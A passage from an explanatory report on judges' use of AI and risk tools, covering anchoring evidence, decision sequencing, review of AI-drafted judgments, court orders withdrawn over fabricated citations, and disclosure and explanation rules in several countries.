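There is much more evidence on how professional judges react to numbers from other sources. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants, including 2,177 legal professionals or law students. In the experiments they review, judges' awards of damages shifted towards figures from a television court show, inadmissible evidence and a meritless objection. In German experiments, participants, including professional judges, gave prison terms closer to the prosecutor's demand even when they knew the demand was random.

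Seeing an anchor moved decisions by 0.58 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers to the same case vary) compared with seeing none. Decisions by people who saw a high anchor and people who saw a low one differed by 0.91 standard deviations. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, and correcting for this reduced the figures to 0.40 and 0.62. If sentences for one case had a standard deviation of ten months, an anchor would therefore move the average sentence by about four months.

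Anchors influenced legal professionals slightly less than other people (0.49 compared with 0.64 in the studies that had a group without an anchor), but this difference could be due to chance. Expertise therefore offers little protection. A second number, such as a counter-offer from the defendant, weakened the anchor's effect in one type of study but not in the other.

Participants in these studies gave amounts of money or lengths of time. The effect may be weaker when a judge chooses between three levels of release. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a review that goes beyond law, also finds smaller effects when people have an incentive to be accurate, as a judge with a real defendant presumably does.

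But there is evidence of anchoring in real courts. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), which found that when someone miscalculated the sentence recommended by American guidelines, the wrong number affected the actual sentence. This resembles what happened to Carter, whose score included another man's missed hearing.

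Much less is known about drafts. No published experiment seems to compare judges who get a generated draft before deciding with judges who get it afterwards, and the trial of JudgeGPT in Pakistan did not vary the timing. The nearest evidence is from outside the courts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the views it suggested, both in their texts and in their own opinions.

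Some lawyers and judges have developed their own precautions. Martin (2026), in *When AI quietly hijacks legal judgment*, advises lawyers to ask a model for three ways of framing a problem, each with its best argument and main weakness, and to tell it not to write a draft yet. Martin runs a company that sells legal AI, and the advice is untested. Following it would at least show a judge that alternatives exist, although she would see only the ones the model produced. The American judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) writes in *Invisible judgments* that every ruling contains many small judgments about framing and assumptions, and that badly designed AI can hide them.

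According to Minnesota Lawyer (2026), Judge Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes has AI draft a ruling in an area he knows well, but only after he has decided the case. Deciding first keeps the draft from influencing the result, but doesn't protect the reasoning in the same way. A judge who writes her own reasons sometimes finds that they don't support the result and changes her mind, whereas a language model will usually produce plausible reasons for whichever result she gives it.

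### Defaults and the effort of disagreeing

A court also has to choose whether the advice appears automatically or only when the judge asks for it. CEPEJ's guidelines lean towards showing it automatically, with a right to opt out. A judge who has to ask for the advice is more likely to have formed a view before she reads it.

If judges have to request the advice, they may do so only when they expect it to agree with them, and those who would benefit most may never ask. A third option is to prepare the advice in every case but hide it until the judge has entered a provisional decision. Psychologists call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they can rely on the advice.

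People also corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took a little extra work, according to a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In the study, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked tables of emissions data already filled in with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants with a more negative attitude to AI corrected more entries, including some that were right, but were still more accurate overall. People treated the next seven tables the same whether the AI's first three were right or wrong.

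For the tenancy assistant, the practical test is to count the steps needed to approve a draft and to reject one. If approving takes one click and rejecting means writing four pages from scratch, the judge has a reason to approve the draft that is unrelated to the tenant's case. A court could make rejecting a draft less work by having the assistant also prepare a neutral template that sets out the parties, the claims and the disputed issues, but no result. The court could also make approval slower, for example by requiring the judge to open the lease first, although she may learn to click through that too.

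An official who changes RisCanvi's rating also needs a different person to validate the change, while an official who confirms the rating does not. Officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The interface may not explain this, because few participants accepted the wrong rating when Agudo and colleagues copied the two buttons. Those participants did not need a colleague's approval to disagree, and they had far clearer evidence than a prison official usually has.

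### Having to explain a departure

A court can require judges to give a reason when they depart from the advice. The best argument for such a rule is that some departures are careless. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which people identified images with the help of an AI they knew was 85% accurate. When the experiment made participants more concerned about how others saw them, they followed the AI less often, by 4.5 percentage points, and the answers they gave instead were right only about a quarter of the time. A judge who wants to look independent in a full courtroom might do something similar, and having to write down a reason could stop her.

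Written reasons would also help a court recognise poor habits. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges, some of whom decided better than the algorithm and some worse. Those who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although the address did little to predict misbehaviour. If judges often give "lives in another state" as a reason, a colleague can point out the habit. A drop-down menu on which most judges choose "other" would not reveal it.

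Judges may stop departing from the advice if explaining a departure becomes too unpleasant. China is the best place to look for this effect because its courts have built a duty to explain departures into their software. The Diplomat (2019) reported that many courts were developing programs that send judges similar past cases, and that some had tried an "abnormal judgment warning" for decisions that differed significantly from those cases. *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* (Chen, 2022) reports that the supreme court's information centre later announced that its system was connected to the desk of every working judge.

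*Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) uses fieldwork and documents to describe how the alerts work. Judges must search for similar cases before they rule, and court authorities often define what counts as similar. If a draft judgment differs from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, the system issues a warning, and some platforms propose a correction. The judge must then justify the difference to the court's leadership before continuing.

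In Luo's account, this creates a presumption against independent reasoning. Judges start from the recommended outcome and look for precedents that support it. Judges at one court in Jiangsu province said that a related platform, which drafts whole judgments from templates, offered "multiple-choice justice".

Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) reports that China's top judge, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must keep an "assistive" role. China Daily's *Chinese courts must implement AI system by 2025* reports that the supreme court's 2022 opinion lets users decline AI help, but also allows AI results to be used as references in supervising and managing judicial work.

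Luo doesn't report how many alerts led judges to change a draft, or how many of those drafts contained real mistakes. An alert that catches a sentence above the legal maximum is useful to everyone. Court leaders also supervised Chinese judges before the software was introduced, so the pressure can't come from the alerts alone. One provincial High Court described the change as going from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

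Under the Chinese rule, a judge who departs from the advice must give a reason, before she rules, to a superior who can influence her career, while a judge who follows it need not give one. Another court could instead have the judge put a one-sentence reason in the case file, where the parties and an appeal court can read it, whether or not she follows the advice. Agreeing would then take as much effort as disagreeing. CEPEJ's advice that judges need not justify departures at all removes the pressure to agree with the tool, but also the check on careless departures. Most systems already require judges to give reasons for their decisions, so a sentence about the score would add little work. If the requirement fails, it will probably be because judges use a stock phrase such as "having considered all the circumstances", which doesn't explain why they followed or rejected the advice.

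### Time pressure and uneven blame

American judges usually decide on bail within minutes. A judge can read a recommended level in a second but would need most of the hearing to find out why it might be wrong.

AI could relieve this pressure, but a court may use the time saved to hear more cases. In Shenzhen, where judges work with an AI system, each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, about three every working day and 249 more than the year before (Zheng, 2026, *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*). Judges may have had as long as before to think about each case if the system saved them time on typing and searching; otherwise, they had about a third less.

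A separate problem is that judges are more exposed to blame for releasing someone than for detaining him. If a judge releases someone with a high score and police arrest him for a violent crime, everyone can see it, whereas nobody will ever know if a person she detained would have been harmless. Following the score is therefore safer for her, as the study accompanying CEPEJ's Charter warned.

Albright's study of Kentucky supports this idea. Kentucky judges already received a risk level for each defendant before June 2011, when a new policy began recommending that they not require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk had not changed, so Albright could compare the change in low- and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk cases, which came with no such recommendation.

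Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, so some of this rise could have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases, and concluded that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the border between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points among people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors, even though judges could have learned little from the risk level in those cases.

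A simplified version of Albright's reasoning shows how this can happen. Let p be the chance that the defendant misbehaves, c the cost to the judge if he does, and d the cost of being strict. The judge is lenient if

p × c < d

For a defendant with p = 0.3, c = 10 and d = 2.5, the expected cost of leniency is 3, which is more than d, so the judge is strict. If a lenient recommendation shifts some of the blame away from her and lowers c to 8, the expected cost falls to 2.4 and she is lenient, although her view of the defendant is the same. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright adds that mistakes become more costly when judges go against a recommendation. With p = 0.2, the judge would normally be lenient, since 2 is less than 2.5. If a strict recommendation raised c to 13, the expected cost would be 2.6 and she would be strict.

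The Kentucky data do not test that last example, because the policy gave no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges may also have become more lenient because they took the policy as an instruction rather than because they felt safer. Interviews add some support for the role of blame. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they engaged with the scores strategically. Esthappan argues that scores may lend legitimacy to decisions made under competing pressures.

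One response is to show judges the scores without a recommended level, as Kentucky did before 2011. This would leave more of the decision to them, but it would remove the protection from blame that seems to have made them more willing to release people without money bail. A court could instead keep the recommendation and protect judges more evenly by announcing in advance that it will defend any judge who gave a sound reason, whichever way she decided. This won't help much against hostile press coverage, or against voters if the judge is elected.

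### A sequence for Carter's hearing

Suppose Carter's court uses the Calaveras matrix and both earlier problems arise at once: the missed hearing belongs to his namesake, and he has threatened his neighbour. The court could arrange the decision like this:

1. Before the hearing, staff send the nine answers to both lawyers, without points or scores. The defence lawyer produces the file about the namesake, and staff delete the missed hearing. Carter's scores are now 3 and 4 instead of 4 and 5.
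2. The judge hears both sides while the scores remain hidden. She asks whether anything matters that a criminal record would not show, and the prosecutor mentions the threat.
3. She enters a provisional order on her screen: release, reminders of court dates and no contact with the neighbour. She adds "threat to neighbour" as her reason.
4. The screen shows the scores and the recommended Level 1 beside her own order. It also shows whether anyone changed the recommendation on the way, because pretrial officers can override these tools too, as Riley (2024) found in research that included interviews with 74 people who work in the pretrial system. Both lawyers may comment.
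5. She makes the final order and confirms or rewrites her reason. Here she accepts Level 1 and keeps the no-contact condition.
6. If she had become stricter after seeing the score, a second judge would look at the case the same day. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party should resolve disagreements between a person and an AI. This version limits the idea to changes that could cost someone their freedom.

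Each step has a price:

| Added step | What it guards against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers check the nine answers | Wrong data | Staff time, and a defence lawyer who is available before the hearing |
| Scores stay hidden | Anchoring | Lawyers can argue about the score only at the end |
| Provisional order | Confirming the advice without thinking | About a minute, and the judge may cling to her first impression |
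| Both orders side by side | Treating the tool's answer as the default | Changes to the software |
| A reason either way | Careless departures and careless agreement | Writing time, and stock phrases |
| Second judge | Being drawn towards a harsher order | Another judge's time, and perhaps more hours in jail for the defendant |

Hiding the scores will not work perfectly, because a judge who knows the points table can calculate them from the nine answers. The sequence also makes hearings longer. If it adds three minutes to each one, a court with 30 hearings in a morning needs another hour and a half, and defendants at the end of the list wait longer in custody.

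A court that can take only one of these steps should probably have the nine answers checked. In Agudo and colleagues' experiments, people who had formed a sound view often gave it up when they saw wrong advice. If the lawyers correct the record in time, the judge never sees the wrong score.

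## Checking AI-generated research and drafts before signing

A judge needs more time to check an AI-generated draft judgment than the nine answers behind Carter's bail score, because any sentence in the draft could be wrong and a judge who signs it adopts them all. The American federal guidance recommends verifying such text, which involves several checks, some much harder than others.

### What to check

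Suppose the tenancy assistant drafts a judgment that orders a tenant to pay her rent arrears despite damp in the flat. The draft cites a precedent for the rule that tenants must give written notice of a defect before they withhold rent.

The judge or a clerk should first check that each precedent cited exists by looking it up in a legal database, because the AI assistant may confirm a case it invented. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free lookup tool from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit. One version looks up a single citation, and another compares every citation in a document with a database of more than 18 million citations and flags those it can't find. The name, court and date should also match, since an invented case can carry the volume and page number of a real one.

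The next check is whether the quotation is exact. Once the decision is open, searching it for the quoted words takes seconds. Quotations from the lease, the statute and the witness statements need the same check.

Then someone has to read enough of the decision to see whether it supports the rule. The case may be real and the quotation exact, but the words could come from a dissenting judge, or the rule could apply only to, say, commercial leases. A higher court may also have overturned the decision, which lawyers check with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a case. To catch a real case that doesn't support the point, Hicks recommends only a careful read.

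Reviewers may be tempted to stop before this check. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his court filing did not exist. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

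The last check is for anything important that the draft leaves out. For example, the tenant may have argued that she had reported the damp by text message and that this counted as written notice, but the draft never mentions it. This is the hardest check because the others start from something in the draft, while the omitted material could be anywhere in the file. Hicks cites research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings or conceded points that the client did not need to give up.

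A judge can check for omissions by listing each side's arguments from its filings before opening the draft, then marking where the draft answers each one. This won't reveal a point of law that both sides missed.

Fluent text makes all of these errors harder to notice. A clerk who is unsure about a case often shows it, for example with a vague sentence or a note in the margin. A language model can describe an invented case in the same confident style as a real one, so good writing is no longer a sign that someone has done the research.

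### Two orders that American judges withdrew

In summer 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers found serious errors in them. Staff had used generative AI in both cases.

Judge Julien Neals's court in New Jersey issued an opinion on 30 June in a securities case against the company CorMedix. Three weeks later, the company's lawyers sent the court a list of mistakes in the opinion, and Neals withdrew it the next day. He issued a new one on 19 August.

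On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency order, blocking a state law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and universities. Two days later, the state's lawyers pointed out errors in the order, and the court replaced it with a corrected version.

In a letter to Neals, Senator Chuck Grassley (2025), chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, described the errors in the first opinion. Arrington (2026) described those in the Mississippi order in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*.

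| Case | Error | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| CorMedix | Two statements that the defendants had not made, according to their lawyers | Searching the cited documents |
| CorMedix | Quotations that the cited decisions do not contain | Searching the decisions |
| CorMedix | Motions to dismiss reported as denied when courts had granted them | Reading how the cases ended |
| Mississippi | Eleven plaintiffs who were not parties, and two defendants whom nobody had sued | Comparing the names with the court's own file |
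| Mississippi | Four phrases that do not appear in the state law | Searching the law |
| Mississippi | Statements from four people who appear nowhere in the record | Looking for the statements |
| Mississippi | A precedent that does not exist | Looking it up |

Most of these checks take a minute or two and need no legal judgment. Catching three of the seven kinds of error would have required looking up court decisions. The other four concerned the parties, the evidence and the text of one state law.

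### What the judges said had gone wrong

Grassley asked both judges whether they or their staff had used AI. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers (the judge and his personal staff) already prohibited generative AI for research and drafting, but he had communicated this only verbally. The intern's law school also banned its use during internships.

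Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to bring together public information from the case file. Both judges added that their chambers normally review every draft at several levels, including citation checks, but that an early draft had gone onto the docket, the court's official record of the case, without this review.

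If these accounts are right, the reviewers never saw the drafts, so they had no chance to catch the errors. Each court had review procedures but nothing that stopped an unreviewed draft from becoming an order. Neither judge says in his letter who put the draft on the docket or whether he had read it himself.

A judge's control over AI output therefore depends on clerks and interns. Neals did not know the research came from a chatbot, so he could not question it on that basis. He had already used his freedom to reject AI output by banning it, but the ban made no difference once a staff member secretly used a chatbot and the draft skipped review.

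### What they changed

Neals put his ban in writing and says he strengthened the review of opinions. A written rule makes clear what is allowed, but this intern had already broken two rules. A ban may also make staff less willing to admit they used AI, and a reviewer who doesn't know AI was used may check less carefully.

The ban is also hard to define. Neals distinguishes generative AI used for drafting from ordinary research tools, which now have AI features that users can't avoid. Even the citation checker in his chambers includes AI, so he tells his clerks to verify its results.

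Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently before he receives it. Staff must also print every cited case from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and attach it to the final draft. This should catch invented precedents, because staff will not find them in the database. It also lets the judge check quotations and read the relevant passages.

But the second clerk would have caught only one of the Mississippi errors in the table from printed cases. Finding the others would require comparing the draft with the case file and the state law. A better version of the rule would require staff to attach the list of parties, the statute and each piece of evidence that the draft cites. The court's docketing staff could refuse any order lacking any of these attachments or a reviewer's signature, which would also stop drafts that skipped review.

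### What happened on appeal

Wingate's corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist, even though anyone could have looked it up. The news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned the citation in July 2025, according to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026).

Wingate called the mistakes "clerical". In his letter to Wingate, Grassley (2025) objected that invented quotations and witnesses were substantive errors. He also contrasted Wingate's refusal to explain them with another case in the same court, where a lawyer had to explain non-existent citations under oath. Wingate later told the Senate that by "clerical" he meant a failure to confirm information, not errors in the core legal reasoning.

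On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, cancelled the longer-lasting injunction that Wingate had issued after the first order and told the district court to give the case to another judge. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one appeals judge had asked whether the panel could be sure the made-up citations had not influenced the decision.

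That question is hard for any judge who signs a draft containing false authorities. She may have reached her conclusion independently, but the written reasons are the main evidence of how she decided, and part of them is fictional. The Fifth Circuit also criticised Wingate's reading of Supreme Court precedents, so the AI errors were not its only reason for intervening. One of the three judges joined only the final paragraph of the opinion, which cancelled the injunction and reassigned the case.

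The appeal judges could examine the original order because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion. Wingate and Neals had both removed their faulty orders from public view so that nobody would rely on them. A court could prevent such reliance just as well by leaving the order public and marking every page as withdrawn, which would also let others learn which checks had failed.

### How many court filings contain invented citations

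The best-known count of cases involving hallucinations in legal filings is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris. It contained 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Hicks reports that more than 800 of the cases involve licensed lawyers, but most involve people representing themselves. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK.

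Some lawyers have made the same mistake repeatedly. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a California lawyer who relied on fictitious or inaccurate cases in three filings. A federal judge barred him from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

In his database *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin counts decisions in which a court found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some rulings by judges where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not try to count all fake citations or all uses of AI. A case enters the database only if someone notices the error, the court writes about it and Charlotin hears of it. According to the company Vaquill (2026), 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on 12 October 2026 were from the United States. American court records are unusually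 easy to search, so this doesn't show that American lawyers are more careless than others.

The count can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI or how many citations those contained. There is also no official American figure to compare it with; the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it did not systematically track such incidents in filings nationally. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. That seems right for the invented citations that courts have noticed, given how many documents courts receive, but it doesn't tell us how many errors go unnoticed.

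The number of new cases appears to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes this largely to better AI models and tools.

Part of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The database grew by 150 cases between mid-October and Robert's article on 23 November, but only 117 of its cases were from the fourth quarter. If both figures are from the same day, at least 33 of the additions came from earlier quarters, so the third-quarter figure may still rise.

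A real decline in invented cases would also be less reassuring if misdescribed actual cases replaced them. A lookup tool immediately shows that an invented case does not exist, but the opposing lawyer and the judge may both miss that an actual case does not support the point it is cited for.

In both of the withdrawn orders, a party's lawyers alerted the court. This protection is weaker in the tenancy court, where a tenant may have no lawyer. It may also weaken when both sides depend on AI. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, June 2026) reported that a judge had removed lawyers after discovering that both sides were using AI.

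### Why checking a few citations is not enough

A court can measure how often its own tool is wrong. Suppose clerks check every citation in 50 of the tenancy assistant's drafts, each with 20 citations, and find that 20 of the 1,000 are either invented or do not support the point. The estimated rate of false citations is 2%, and the true rate is probably between about 1% and 3%. The range would be wider if the errors were clustered in a few drafts.

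An error rate of 2% per citation sounds low, but the chance that a draft with 20 citations contains at least one false one is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. If the judge receives forty such drafts in a morning, around 13 of them will have a false citation.

Suppose she checks five citations at random in each draft. If exactly one of the 20 is false, she will miss it three times out of four. If all five are correct, the chance that the draft contains at least one false citation falls only from 33% to about 26% (1 − 0.98¹⁵), so a clean sample should reassure her only slightly.

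If she checks the whole draft whenever the sample contains an error, about 24% of all drafts will still go out with a false citation. Better tools help, but even at an error rate of 0.2%, about 4% of drafts would contain a false citation, and the chance of at least one such draft among forty would be about 80%.

These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice, errors may cluster, for instance in drafts about an unusual kind of lease. Fewer drafts would then be affected, but each would contain more errors, and a random sample would be more likely to include one. The judge could therefore check everything in unusual cases.

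### Whether checking takes longer than the tool saves

Suppose the judge would need three hours to read the precedents and write the tenancy judgment herself, not counting the parties' filings, which she has to read either way. With the assistant, she spends 30 minutes reading and editing the draft. For each of its 20 citations, she also spends two minutes confirming that the case exists and the quotation is exact, and another five reading enough of the case to see whether it supports the point. Checking the citations takes 140 minutes, which brings the total to 170, so the assistant saves her ten minutes.

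If she checks only five citations, the total falls to 65 minutes in most cases and she saves nearly two hours, but about a quarter of her judgments will contain a false citation. Many busy users would probably save time this way, so a report of faster work is of little use unless it also covers how much of the output people checked. The trial of JudgeGPT in Pakistan, for example, did not measure how often judges opened the cited sources.

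A bulk lookup can test whether all 20 cases exist in a single pass, so the court has no reason to check only a sample for that. Tenancy judgments also tend to rely on the same precedents, so the court can keep a list of those a clerk has already read, with the exact point each one supports. If 15 of the 20 citations are on the list, the judge has only five left to check. She again needs 65 minutes, but this time someone has checked every citation. The list works only if the draft uses each case for the point recorded there and someone updates the list when the law changes.

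The tool saves less time in a case that raises a new question, because few of the precedents will be on the list and the judge has to read them properly anyway. A draft may also slow her down in such a case, since she has to work out what the draft leaves out as well as what the law is.

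## Disclosing the use of AI, giving reasons and hearing challenges

A judge may sign the same text after checking every citation in the tenancy assistant's draft or none of them, and the tenant sees only the signed judgment. If she suspects that nobody examined the draft, she has to argue from what the court disclosed about the tool, the reasons the court gave and any mistakes left in the judgment.

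### A judge who published his prompts

In January 2023, a Colombian appeal judge ruled that a health insurer could not charge an autistic boy's family fees for his therapy. He wrote in the judgment that he was using ChatGPT to extend his arguments, and included four questions with the chatbot's answers. One question was whether courts should grant claims of this kind. Colombia's Constitutional Court (Corte Constitucional) reviewed the case partly to determine whether the judge or ChatGPT had decided it. In August 2024, its *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) held that the use of ChatGPT had not made the judgment invalid.

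The judge set out the applicable law, a precedent with very similar facts and his own conclusion before the ChatGPT passage. He also testified under oath that he had made the decision himself. But the judgment would look the same if he had asked ChatGPT first and put its answers at the end, so the finding depends heavily on his testimony.

The Corte Constitucional still criticised his disclosure as only partial. It had tested ChatGPT and found that the answers changed depending on whether the user claimed to be a judge or a student, or gave no context, so printing the questions and answers doesn't fully explain how the output came about. One answer also named the wrong statute as the source of the fee exemption, although the judge had said he had checked the information.

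To meet the ruling's standard of transparency, a Colombian judge who uses AI has to:

- tell the parties
- explain why he is competent to use it, for example because he has had training
- describe how the system works, including its limits
- explain any reasoning that involves AI fully and intelligibly
- disclose the data used and their place in the decision
- justify why AI was necessary and suitable.

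A judge must also verify the output and protect personal data. He may ask a general-purpose chatbot what autism is, but not how to resolve a case. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), which administers Colombia's courts, explains in its summary of the ruling that a decision is invalid if AI makes it without a judge's own assessment.

### How much a court should disclose

Few other courts have to disclose as much:

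| Rule | What it requires | Who learns of the AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia, T-323 | All six points above | The parties |
| AI Act, Article 26, from December 2027 | Notice that a high-risk tool makes or assists decisions about a person | The person concerned |
| Brazil, Resolution 615/2025 | An automatic internal record when generative AI helps to draft a decision | The court, and the parties if the judge chooses to mention it |
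| US federal interim guidance | Users should consider whether to disclose | Whoever the user decides to tell |
| English judicial guidance | No general duty to describe research or preparatory work | Possibly nobody |

CEPEJ's Charter, which is not binding, would also have courts tell litigants about earlier AI processing so that they can object to it.

The main argument for disclosure is that parties can't challenge what they don't know about. In August 2026, a South African judge ordered a borrower to return a Mercedes after using ChatGPT to compare his payments with the bank's ledger. Mawson (2026), in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*, reports that the judge disclosed this and added, "I have interrogated this reconciliation and am satisfied that it is accurate." The borrower could have checked the figures anyway, but the disclosure gives him a reason to look for any payments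 the chatbot left out. He might also want to know whether his bank records went to a public service. South Africa's judiciary had only a draft AI policy in October 2026.

Disclosure can also give the losing side something to attack, even if the help was harmless. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, the South African lawyer Dario Milo (2026) recalls writing the first draft of an arbitrator's award as a trainee in 1999, under the arbitrator's direction. The losing company learned this from the arbitrator's fee record and took the matter to the Supreme Court of Appeal. It lost because the parties had agreed to the assistance and the arbitrator had used his own judgment. A judge who discloses that AI corrected her punctuation might fear a similar challenge. If she had to address all six Colombian points for a grammar check, she would probably stop using the tool or stop disclosing that she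 used it.

Secrecy of deliberation is a stronger objection. Judges need to be able to test ideas without defending each one in public. Suppose the tenancy judge asks the assistant for the landlord's best argument and then rules for the tenant. If she has to publish her prompts, the landlord will quote the answer in his appeal.

A reasonable compromise would be to require disclosure when AI supplies facts, authorities or reasoning, but not when it checks spelling or transcribes a hearing. The parties would learn what the tool did without seeing every prompt. Brazil's internal record could support the disclosure if someone disputed it. Without disclosure, the record does little to help a tenant who doesn't know it contains anything about her case.

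### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act requires more than notice. When a deployer, in this case a court, bases a decision on a high-risk tool's output, it must give the person affected "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. This duty applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

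A reasoned judgment should already contain the main elements of the decision, but the tool's role would be new information. For example, the court might have to tell the tenant that the assistant wrote the whole draft and that the judge rewrote only the part about damp.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 does not cover tools outside the high-risk class, such as a program that only searches and summarises published case law. EU or national law can also restrict the right, and the Act does not invalidate a judgment if the court fails to explain. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the duties postponed to December 2027, but because it depends on the high-risk classification, it will probably have little effect on courts before then.

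The GDPR already gives people a right to information about automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The CJEU held in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be.

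Such an explanation would suit Carter well. If the court told him that his scores would be lower without the missed hearing, he would spot the error immediately. A generated draft is harder to explain this way, because if the court removed a witness statement and ran the tenancy assistant again, the new draft might differ for reasons unrelated to that statement.

The CJEU also held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the protected information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. In *State v. Loomis*, the developer of COMPAS could keep its method secret.

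The judgment is less useful against courts because it concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. After SCHUFA, this can include a score that someone else draws on strongly, but not a decision that the judge really makes herself. A litigant may therefore have to show that the judge lacked control before she can demand the information that would help her prove it. Article 86 avoids this problem because it also covers decisions that humans make with a tool's help. Carter would face another difficulty in the EU because the separate directive for criminal courts has no matching provision on the logic of automated decisions.

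### An award without a single real authority

Some litigants go further and argue that no human decided their case. In the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a care provider had claimed about $1.2 million from the health authorities. An arbitrator the two sides had chosen from an agreed list dismissed the claim because the provider had given notice too late. He cited one article and four decisions in support, but nobody could find any of them.

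Justice Martin Sheehan set the award aside on 22 April 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), this was the first publicly reported annulment of an award because of AI-generated reasoning. The health authority had objected that no expert had testified that the arbitrator used AI. Sheehan answered that civil cases require proof only on the balance of probabilities. Because all the legal authorities behind the arbitrator's own reasoning were fictitious, Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority to AI and failed to check the result.

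The false citations are good evidence that the arbitrator used AI and checked little, but they don't show whether he chose the outcome himself. He could have decided that the notice was late and then asked a chatbot for supporting cases. Sheehan largely answers this objection by treating writing the reasons as part of deciding. A decision-maker may discover only while writing that a first impression was wrong, and reading real cases might have made this arbitrator reconsider. The Colombian judge was in a better position because his judgment gave his own reasons before ChatGPT's answers.

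Sheehan also relied on the secrecy of deliberations. Arbitrators may not discuss a pending decision with outsiders, and he warned that a decision-maker who enters confidential material into an AI tool may break that rule. Secrecy can therefore be a reason not to use AI, as well as a reason not to disclose its use.

The arbitrator may have been right about the law, since the Quebec Superior Court noted that the province's Court of Appeal had accepted a similar notice requirement in another contract. Courts may not correct legal errors in arbitral awards, so a badly reasoned award written by a human could have survived. The court set this one aside because of how the arbitrator had apparently written it. The parties now need a new arbitrator, who may dismiss the claim again.

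Sheehan's ruling left room for an award to stand despite a false reference or AI-assisted drafting, if AI played a minimal part or affected a less important issue. He also said that on an ordinary appeal, a decision might survive a procedural breach if it contained no error. That makes the ruling harder to apply to judges, whose decisions are usually challenged on appeal.

### *FJL v TGO*

A South African appeal court faced this problem three months later. A divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting (temporary) judge ordered that they stay, and in a later judgment put that order into effect while the father sought to appeal. The father's lawyers then listed mistakes in the authorities cited in the later judgment. The mother's lawyers agreed that the list was accurate, and a senior law librarian confirmed it.

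In the High Court of South Africa's judgment of 31 July 2026 in *FJL v TGO*, Judge Ingrid Opperman refers to 11 discrepancies, although her table has 12 rows. Eight rows concern real cases with wrong or conflicting references, and three concern quotations that the acting judge had misattributed or altered. The remaining row concerns *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, a nonexistent case that he cited in five paragraphs. He had credited the mother's junior lawyer with some of the references, but both sides agreed that the lawyer had supplied none of the incorrect ones.

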